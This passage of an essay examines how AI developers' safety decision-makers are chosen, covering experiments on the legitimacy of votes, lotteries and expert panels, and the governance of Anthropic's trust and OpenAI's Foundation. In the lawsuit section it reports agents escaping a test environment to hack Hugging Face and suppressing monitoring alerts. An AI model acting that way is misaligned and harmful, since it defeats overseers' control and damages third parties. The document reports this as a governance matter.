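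Among students who wanted the fine, those who got it by a vote were 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round. The extra sessions suggest that only about a fifth of this difference arises because winning a vote reveals that other members are well disposed, which makes cooperating less risky. Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that adopted the fine by vote than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to the larger number of supporters in the groups that adopted it.

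The students who voted against the fine are the better test of acceptance, because they had not wanted it. In the first round, the vote made no difference to how much they cooperated. Over the following rounds they cooperated more if their group had voted for the fine, but partly because they kept meeting supporters, who were cooperating more. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared only groups that had split two against two, cooperation was 52% under a fine adopted by vote and 44% under an imposed one. There were just 11 such groups, so the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

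The benefit of a vote may also depend on the task. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed the result in the original data using a different statistical method, but found no such effect in an experiment where participants did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. One reading is that voting helps mainly when people need to trust each other to comply. If so, a staff vote on a pause might help when engineers suspect that another team will keep training through it, but add very little when they lose nothing by obeying, whatever their colleagues do.

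A vote is not always the best way to choose a leader. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam and colleagues (1998) gave small groups a survival exercise and found that groups with a randomly selected leader did better than groups whose leader was selected systematically. *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, a university teacher's blog post, describes the selection methods. The formal method was a test of leadership qualities, and the informal one let groups choose however they saw fit. The "random" method used alphabetical order of surname, which is not strictly random but has no obvious connection to ability or ambition.

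In a second experiment, groups with random leaders also outperformed groups with no leader, and Haslam and colleagues report that their followers stuck more closely to the group's decision. They suggest that leaders who win a selection may assert their personal superiority and so weaken the group's sense of unity. They also asked people who had not taken part what they expected, and the answers confirmed that the result was counterintuitive. A developer that chose its safety leads by lot might therefore get more cooperation from colleagues but look careless to outsiders.

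The farmers responded less to randomly chosen monitors, while the survival groups worked better under randomly chosen leaders. The Ugandan monitor could punish people who gained by disobeying, whereas everyone in a survival group presumably wanted the right answer. Someone who has to stop a colleague's profitable work may need a mandate from the people affected, and someone who coordinates a team with a shared aim may do better without having competed with teammates for the job. If so, election would suit the person who orders a pause better than the head of a red team, which attacks the developer's own systems to find dangerous behaviour. This explanation is a guess, and neither experiment tested it.

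### Who sits on the panel

People may react to a committee's make-up even if they know nothing about how its members were chosen. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018), in *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, asked a representative sample of Americans to read an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing sexual harassment policies. The researchers compared reactions to all-male committees and committees of four men and four women, and they also varied the committee's decision.

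*All Male Panels?*, by Clayton and colleagues, reports that readers thought a committee's decision against women's interests was more legitimate if half its members were women. It also reports that all-male committees lost the most trust when they rolled back women's rights, but lost some even when they did not.

This is better evidence about acceptance than the first-round results at Brown, because the effect appeared for decisions that many readers presumably disliked. It is also uncomfortable, because a policy that harms women does no less harm when four women help decide it. Their presence could be a good reason to accept the policy if it shows that somebody understood the harm and argued about it, but a newspaper reader can't tell whether that happened. A developer that expected opposition to a release could appoint a few members of the affected groups, give them no real power, and perhaps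 still gain some credibility.

The American experiment varied who was on the committee but not how they had been selected. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo varied both in survey experiments for *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*. More than 17,000 respondents in 12 democracies judged local councils that were all male, gender-balanced without a quota, or gender-balanced because of one. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Voters Prefer Gender Balance*, people preferred balance even when it came from a quota, although critics say that quotas are undemocratic and damage an institution's standing.

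For these respondents, an unpopular selection rule did not cancel the benefit of a more representative body. It is harder to say what would make a safety committee representative. The public can easily see why women should help decide a policy on sexual harassment, but a model that might help someone attack a power grid puts almost everyone at risk, and no single characteristic determines who should serve on the committee.

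### Liking the outcome

Much of the apparent respect for a decision-maker may be satisfaction with the decision. Psychologists distinguish outcome favourability, the degree to which a decision gives a person what they wanted, from procedural fairness, the fairness of the process used to reach it. Tyler's work on why people obey the law gives procedure a central role and has encouraged hope that authorities can win acceptance for unpopular decisions by making them fairly.

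*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 Swedish experiments on whether the way a decision is made affects people's acceptance of it. In 18 of them, participants read about an imagined decision, most often whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They first said whether they wanted a ban. They then learned what the decision was and who had made it (residents in a referendum, local politicians or expert officials, depending on the experiment). Finally, they rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision, using seven-point scales.

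The other nine experiments used real money. The researchers gave school classes the equivalent of about $290 each and asked them to choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. Each class discussed the choice for roughly 20 minutes, and then a randomly assigned procedure determined the decision. Some experiments compared different kinds of decision-maker, and others varied details such as whether voting was secret or whether representatives were elected or chosen by lottery.

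Esaiasson and colleagues estimate that a favourable outcome affects acceptance about twice as much as the procedure does. Even this may overstate the effect of procedure, because many of the comparisons were between a direct vote and a decision by experts or politicians, and the researchers consider a direct vote probably the most effective procedure a government has. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made any difference to acceptance.

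In an experiment with 312 adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, a referendum increased acceptance by making the process seem fairer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by expert officials, and perceived fairness affected acceptance with a coefficient of 0.378. The indirect effect on acceptance was therefore 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378). The direct effect was −0.011, so the total effect was 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome had a total effect of 0.397, about four times as large.

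People can judge a procedure to be fairer without becoming much more willing to accept its outcome. Across the eight experiments that compared a direct vote with expert officials, participants rated the vote significantly fairer in seven but were significantly more willing to accept the result in only three.

People who got their way also judged the same procedure to be fairer than people who did not. This is a problem for surveys that find a link between perceived fairness and acceptance, since both may come from liking the result. In 2009 the researchers reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that experimentally changed the procedure, of which three measured whether people accepted the decision.

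The Swedish results are not conclusive, because most of the participants were 16 to 19 years old and the worst that could happen to them was missing a party. A further experiment by the same team addressed the participants' age by asking a random sample of Swedish adults to consider whether to allow local bans on begging, a national issue at the time. The results confirmed the main findings. The low stakes are a more serious limitation, but other research cited by Esaiasson and colleagues suggests that higher stakes would weaken the effect of procedure further. Surveys in Switzerland and the United States found that procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Work by Skitka and colleagues similarly suggests that people with a strong moral conviction about the right outcome care little about how it is reached. Safety staff who believe that a release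 could kill people have that sort of conviction, and so do some of their critics.

Procedure may matter mainly to the losers. Winners don't need to ask who decided or how, whereas losers might accept a disappointing result if they think they had a fair hearing. Esaiasson and colleagues tested for this pattern and found no evidence of it, but Clayton and colleagues found that women's presence on a committee made decisions that went against women more acceptable. The results may differ because an all-male committee on sexual harassment suggests to readers that women have been shut out, while a decision by school officials seems ordinary. They may also differ because Esaiasson and colleagues asked each participant what he or she wanted, while Clayton and colleagues varied whether the decision served women as a group.

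A minor finding from the classroom experiment helps explain why consultation mattered so much to Axon's ethics board. Letting pupils discuss the money before a direct vote did not make the process seem significantly fairer to them than a vote without discussion. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that these pupils already had a vote, so discussion gave them little extra influence. Axon's board members had no vote and could influence the decision only by being consulted.

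Another study Esaiasson worked on combined experiments with a real-world case to examine how politicians can respond to citizens. Listening to people and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following the majority did, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention. Those who lost were reluctant to believe that they had. An AI developer that carefully explains a pause to its staff may therefore persuade the undecided, while those who most wanted to continue may think the explanation was for show.

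### Moderating Facebook posts

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) is the experiment closest to the setting of a technology company. It compared how legitimate people consider a social network's decisions about removing posts when those decisions are made by paid contractors, algorithms, panels of experts, or juries of ordinary users. Pan and colleagues expected people to see juries as the most legitimate, because jurors would be independent of the company and would make its decisions somewhat more democratic.

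The researchers started with 58 real Facebook posts involving incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation, and picked nine whose removal people strongly disagreed about. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four posts and read a short text on which of the four processes had judged each one. The researchers decided at random whether a post had supposedly stayed up or come down, and participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

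For each decision, participants answered five questions, including whether the process was trustworthy, whether it could be fair, and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers were added into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. They also scored 1.0 higher than contractors, but with so few participants that difference could easily be chance. This result doesn't show that people consider experts and contractors equally legitimate.

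Moving from strong disagreement with the decision to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained about 27% of the variation in scores. The Swedish finding therefore seems to hold for company decisions too, at least when people have firm views on the issue.

In explaining their answers, half of the participants who found the expert panel most trustworthy mentioned its training and knowledge. About a quarter of all participants worried that contractors would carry out Facebook's own agenda, while only 2% said anything similar about experts or juries. Yet just 8% of those who considered experts the most impartial gave independence from the company as a reason, and the figure for juries was 6%, so being seen as independent evidently did little to make either group seem impartial.

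Juries lost support because people distrusted the other users who might sit on them. About 30% of participants feared that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the selection wasn't rigorous enough. One said that the jurors could be "just about anybody" and that some kind of selection process would make a difference. Perceived impartiality evidently wasn't enough to make people want algorithms to decide. A slight majority named them the most impartial of the four decision-makers, but about a third named them the least trustworthy, often because they miss context.

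The preference for experts is weaker evidence about selection than it may appear, because the descriptions did not say who had appointed the experts or who could remove them. One participant asked what the experts were experts in. Pan and colleagues kept the descriptions short to capture existing attitudes. Participants may have imagined a panel of independent scholars, and might have rated it lower if they had learned that Facebook's chief executive had chosen every member.

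Most experiments of this kind probably also understate what a respected institution can get people to accept. Pan and colleagues took their measures from the political scientist James Gibson, who studies the support that courts build up over many years. He distinguishes approval of a particular ruling from a reservoir of goodwill that helps people tolerate rulings they dislike. After the United States Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, compliance was quick and the court's standing did not measurably fall. An invented panel in a 15-minute survey has no such goodwill, and safety committees at AI developers have had far less time than the court to build it.

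### Where a release decision differs

Nearly everyone in these experiments could judge the outcome. A Swedish adult knows whether she wants religious symbols in schools, and a Facebook user can read a post and decide whether it should stay. Release decisions are partly similar, because people can see whether the developer has released the model and may care a good deal. A sales team wants something to sell, for example, and a campaigner may want the whole project to stop. For people who have already made up their minds, whether they like the decision will probably matter more than how the decision-makers were selected, as it did in Sweden and on Facebook.

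It may never become clear how dangerous a model was. If it helps someone design a weapon, years may pass before the harm occurs, and investigators may never trace it to the model. If the developer holds the model back, nobody finds out what it would have done. An outsider with no firm view on whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough therefore can't check whether OpenAI decided correctly. According to the evidential argument in the previous section, such a person should pay more attention to who made the decision and how they were selected.

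People may not judge an AI developer's safety decisions by how the decision-makers were selected. They may rely instead on more visible things, such as how useful the product is or whether they like the company's founder. The experimenters also made sure that participants knew who had decided, and Pan and colleagues removed those who failed to recall it. Most people affected by a model don't know who approved it, and the selection of decision-makers can't increase acceptance among people who never hear about it.

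### A direct test

None of the studies described here varied how an AI developer selects the people who make its safety decisions. A survey experiment could do this fairly cheaply. One starting point is the Norwegian survey experiment in *The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2017), which examined how acceptance of political decisions depends on who the representatives are, how they were selected, and what they decide.

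In the AI version, every participant would read about the same developer, the same model and the same test results. Participants would first say whether they would release the model, so that researchers could identify those who later got a decision they opposed. A committee would then either release the model or hold it back, at random, with one standard set of published reasons for each decision. Its members would have the same qualifications in every version. Only the account of their selection would change:

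- The chief executive appointed them.
- The sitting members chose them.
- The developer's staff elected them.
- An outside official drew them by lot from a list of qualified people.

Participants would rate how willing they were to treat the decision as binding, how fair the process was, and how likely the model was to be safe. The most informative comparison would be among participants who had wanted the opposite decision. If they accepted the decision equally under all four selection rules, that would count against the claim that selection affects acceptance, even if they thought an election or a lottery was much fairer.

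A second round of questions could separate doubts about a committee's judgement from the objection that it had no right to decide. Participants whose committee had released the model would learn that a later investigation had proved the release safe, then rate the decision again. If the gap in ratings between the appointed committee and the one chosen by lottery closed, most objections were probably about competence and bias.

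The survey would need many more people than Pan and colleagues had. It would need about 400 disappointed participants per selection rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect, at the 5% significance level. Since a random decision disappoints about half of those who have a preference, that means 800 people per rule, or 3,200 in total, and more if the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Staff at AI developers would be much harder to recruit, but a study of them could compare two rules and look for a difference twice as large, which would take about 400 people in total.

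People give up nothing by saying they would obey a pause, so the researchers should also run an experiment with money at stake. Participants could work in groups on a task that pays by the minute, while a hidden risk grows that everyone in the group will lose part of their earnings. One member would see an unreliable warning signal and could order a pause, but the others could ignore the order and keep earning. They would not learn during the session whether the danger had been real, and the organisers would settle any losses weeks later. The researchers would measure how long people keep working after the order, and compare groups in which the member who gave it was elected, drawn by lot, or appointed by someone who profits when work continues.

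Elected members might still differ from the others in ability or popularity. To control for this, every group could vote, and the computer could then decide at random whether to follow the vote or pick a member by lot, much as Dal Bó and colleagues did with the fine. Sometimes the draw would pick the person who had also won the vote, without the group knowing. Comparing those groups with groups that knew they had got their winner would isolate the effect of having been elected. In groups of five, the draw would pick the winner only one time in five, so the experiment would need many groups.

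## Directors and trustees: who appoints them and who can remove them

The directors and trustees above the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are appointed, rather than elected or chosen by lot as people in experiments can be. Whoever appoints them can usually also remove them.

A person has authority by appointment when someone entitled to give them the right to make a decision has done so under rules fixed in advance. Most people at work accept most instructions for this reason. An engineer who has never met the head of security will still shut down a training run on her orders, because the chief executive appointed her.

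An appointment only passes on authority the appointer already has. The head of security gets authority from the chief executive, who gets it from the directors, who get it from whoever elected them. Tracing this authority back must go on forever, return to somebody already in the chain, or end with somebody whose authority has a different source. In companies, the chain normally ends with the shareholders, who own the business. Ownership is a good reason to let them decide who runs it, but a much poorer reason to let them decide who may expose strangers to a cyberattack, because they never had that right themselves and so can't pass it on.

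### Where the chain can stop

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its Long-Term Benefit Trust described the usual arrangement, in which stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies often also pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. The case for giving stockholders this control is that they lose money if the directors do badly, so they have a reason to watch the directors.

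Anthropic's objection concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a developer over terms, but most of the people a model might harm cannot. Suppose that releasing a model adds $20 billion to a developer's value but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys $1 trillion of that value and costs everybody else $5 trillion. The shareholders expect to gain $20 billion and lose $10 billion, so directors who serve them should release the model. Everybody else expects to lose $50 billion. Doubling the damage to outsiders would not change the shareholders' calculation, because they can't lose more than they put in. A pension fund that owns shares in every company would bear some of the outside damage and might want more caution, but an investor with most of its money in one developer would not.

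Founders instead base their claim on having started the company and set its purpose. They often know the technology better than any outside director. Later investors know who is in charge when they buy, but their consent covers only themselves. Nobody chose the founders, and they can't be removed if they hold most of the votes.

A third option is a self-perpetuating board or trust, whose sitting members choose their successors. Investors can't threaten its members with dismissal, but nobody else can correct them either, and they may keep choosing people like themselves. This option also leaves the problem of who appoints the appointers, because earlier members chose the later ones and somebody outside the body must have chosen the first.

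A public official can also set conditions on how a company fills its board. An elected attorney general has a mandate independent of the company, and voters in the official's state are among the people a model might harm. But people elsewhere had no vote, and those who voted were probably thinking about crime or consumer fraud. The official also needs some legal power over the company to make it comply.

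Anthropic mixes the first three of these answers, and OpenAI relies mainly on a body that chooses its own members and works under conditions set by officials. Nobody appears to have measured whether staff or the public accept one arrangement more readily than another, so the comparison rests on argument and a few cases.

### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic's investment documents provided for an early version of the trust in 2021, and the company reworked it over the next two years. In 2023 Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

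Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped choose the trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told him that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's board picked the original trustees, and the trustees now pick most of the board. The board's influence over who serves as a trustee weakens as the original trustees leave, because the sitting trustees choose each successor. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, compare this to the way directors of a hospital replace themselves. They are not neutral, since they helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. By October 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five still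 serving. He is therefore the only one of the four current trustees whom Anthropic's board chose directly, though he presumably had a say in choosing the other three.

Anthropic keeps some influence over later appointments. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees choose new trustees themselves but must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often. This makes it easy to replace a trustee who does the job badly, but it would also make it easy to drop a lone dissenter.

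Anthropic states that trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits, and are paid only for their time and service. This removes the conflict in the example above, since a trustee would gain nothing from the $20 billion.

Trustees can still be dependent on Anthropic in some ways, as one appointment in 2026 showed. In January the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic (2026) announced at the same time that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Later that year Cuéllar left the trust to join Anthropic. There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but an outsider can't rule it out, and future trustees now know that a job may follow. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave would deal with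 this with fairly little downside.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the 2022 Nobel prize in economics, joined the trust in the summer. Anthropic said that he would also contribute to its economic research, so he will be helping the company with some of its work while overseeing it. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. One seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public a few days later.

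Bernanke's appointment could make the trust more acceptable to people who know nothing about its rules. His record is a fair reason to expect good judgement from him, but his authority over Anthropic comes only from the trustees who picked him. He had a public mandate at the Federal Reserve, because a president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. That mandate covered monetary policy and ended in 2014.

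### What the trustees control

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. That number was one of five at the start and four of seven by the time of the share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi cautions that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. Without that seat, the trustees would not elect a majority of the board.

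The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can act only through the directors they elect. To get a new chief executive or have the board stop a release, they would have to persuade those directors or replace them. If the other three directors resisted, all four directors elected by the trustees would have to vote the same way. This process could work for a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next week, which the trustees cannot veto.

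Anthropic seems to have intended this. In 2023 it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and focus on extreme, long-range risks. One of its examples was making sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic dangers, rather than put being first to market above everything else.

The trustees also need to know what directors have done in order to judge them. They get advance notice of some major actions and can request any information reasonably needed for the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues add that the company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or when the burden of a request would clearly outweigh its value. The company makes the first judgement on whether a request falls outside the trustees' right to information.

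### The founders' share

The other three directors depend on the founders. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock. One gives employees votes on a few matters, and the table shows the other four.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
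| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Only where the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including who fills the three board seats that the trustees don't. The seven founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Without a majority, the 50.1% normally follows the split of the Class A votes. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

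Anthropic justifies this by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

The founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them in September 2026, counting some options. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic, so the founders own roughly a tenth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the sale, each founder's stake would be worth a little over $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion. The founders would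 therefore still have a large financial interest in whether Anthropic releases its models, while the trustees have none.

Giving shares away doesn't weaken the founders' control. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep control. Founders who did this would have less reason to put profit first, but they would be just as hard to remove.

The arrangement can end if fewer than three of the seven remain eligible for 90 days in a row. A further 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trustees don't, and the trustees would keep their own seats. The Standard, which carried Reuters' report on the October filing, adds that the board would by then have three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies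 once adopted staggered boards of this kind to slow hostile takeovers, but such boards also make it slower for shareholders to respond to bad directors.

### Nominations and the safety committee

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to run the committee that nominates board candidates, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating committee.

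The trust exists partly to make the board independent of management, but it has let a manager help choose the candidates. This probably adds little to the founders' power, because they already control three seats and nothing reported about the trustees' rights requires the trustees to accept a nominee they don't want. But it gives the founders a formal role in the search for directors, which would matter if the trustees, who are part-time and have other jobs, came to rely on the committee for names.

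The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House. Neither is a founder. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and one of the directors the trustees appointed, is the lead independent director.

### Can anyone overrule the trustees?

In 2024 critics objected that the trust might be powerless, mainly because of a provision Anthropic had disclosed the year before. Most changes to the trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without it. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong and said the required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained seats, but its announcement gave no percentages.

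Critics pointed out that Amazon and Google owned much of the stock. They also imagined an activist fund buying enough shares to reach the threshold, replacing the managers with people who put profit first, and selling once the price had risen. They worried, too, that a clause letting groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement might be another way to weaken the trustees.

According to the prospectus, the trustees' majority on the board, promised in 2023, is now a written right. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. A buyer unconnected with them would get ordinary Class A shares, but all Class A shares together can't exceed 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund can't gain control of matters decided by that vote by buying shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes Anthropic's warning that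 the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors.

The failsafe has survived in another form. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors are therefore much less of a threat to the trustees than critics feared, while the people the trustees are supposed to check are more of one. Anthropic's founders plausibly care more about safety than an activist fund would, but a check on them has to work when they are wrong, and this one would then depend on employees refusing to side with them. It is also unclear whether stockholders could still use the enforcement clause against the trustees.

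Outsiders could not tell from any disclosure whether the trustees would use their powers. The trustees have appointed directors, but there appears to be no public case in which they removed one or elected someone Anthropic's managers opposed. Until that happens, outsiders have to judge the trustees by who chose them and what they stand to gain.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019. In 2024 it began planning a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it.

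This gave California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, power over OpenAI that he didn't have over Anthropic. His office has a duty to protect charitable assets, and OpenAI's founding documents permanently dedicated its assets to a charitable purpose. KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) describes a December 2024 letter in which one of Bonta's deputies relied on those clauses and asked what the assets were worth. More than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups also asked Bonta to intervene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). They argued in their petition that OpenAI would be handing control of a world-altering technology to a few investors and senior employees.

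The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a different restructuring in October 2025, subject to conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns only 26% of the business, but Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's memorandum with Bonta preserves the Foundation's right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The memorandum also gave the Foundation's safety committee its power to halt a release.

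The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, who choose four of seven directors while founders choose the rest. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they decide whether to remove a company director, they are largely judging themselves and their colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

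Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he can oppose a release without having approved the business plan that depends on it. But he can't remove a company director by himself, and anyone who voted with him to remove one would probably sit on both boards.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it has no shareholders to elect its board, and in practice its directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general influenced what the directors can do and, in Kolter's case, which boards he may sit on, but they did not pick any of the directors. Their conditions give outsiders a reason to think the directors' positions are better designed than they would otherwise have been, but very little reason to trust the people who hold them.

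### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, about a year after agreeing the conditions, Bonta sued OpenAI. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office claimed the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, "without proper oversight", to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

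The 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of deficient safety procedures, misleading statements and "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The oversight at issue seems to be mainly the supervision of models during tests, and press accounts mention no claim that the Foundation chose the wrong directors.

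The Foundation is nevertheless a defendant alongside the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under California's law against unfair business practices and one for public nuisance. Neither is for breach of the 2025 memorandum. By suing the Foundation, the state is treating the body that appoints the directors as responsible for what happened under them. This goes further than giving the Foundation powers, as the memorandum did.

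California wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations each by the Foundation and the company, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a business of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements, but the court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

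No court has ruled on the claims. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The reports are a fair point in its favour. The comparison with rivals is a weaker defence, since they may also have tested dangerous models carelessly.

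The case is awkward for anyone who accepted OpenAI's arrangements because a public official had allowed them, since that official now alleges that the company endangered the public while they were in force. Bonta could sue without the Foundation's permission, which is an advantage a public official has over a self-perpetuating body. But he acted four months after the attack, and a lawsuit cannot recover what the agents took.

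### One founder or seven

At Meta and xAI, a single founder has the sort of power that seven people share at Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, contrasts Anthropic's plan to spread power beyond Dario Amodei with SpaceX's recent share sale, which concentrated power in Musk's hands. At Meta and SpaceX the founder is also the chief executive, so the directors who are supposed to supervise him depend on his votes for their seats.

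Sharing the power helps only if the founders judge independently. If each of the seven had a one-in-five chance of misjudging whether a director should be removed, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong about 3% of the time. If they always agreed, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single founder. Anthropic's seven left OpenAI together in 2020, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are siblings, so their majority's error rate would probably be well above 3%. Anthropic also has a trust that could outvote the founders' directors even if all seven founders agreed, and Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent.

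Investors don't seem to suffer much from founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so founder control may not have caused the difference. Share prices also reflect very little of the harm to people who own no shares.

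Meta's record suggests that shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The shareholders evidently saw a danger that the company preferred not to discuss, but they had no way to replace the directors who ignored it.

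### Guardians that investors cannot remove

In *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that the "self-appointed mission guardians" on boards like these may go too far, because investors who disagree can't remove them, and may end up harming both the investors and the mission. They think most critics have missed this danger. Critics usually fear instead that guardians of a mission will give in to commercial pressure.

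Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) sets out Fried and Reiter's main example, Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a largely self-perpetuating board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disputes mostly private for about twenty years. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever holdings, and Fried and Reiter believe the affair contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. The board did not get what it wanted either, because Unilever transferred the rights needed to keep the ice cream on sale there. Fried and Reiter interpret the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 in the same way, although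 an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

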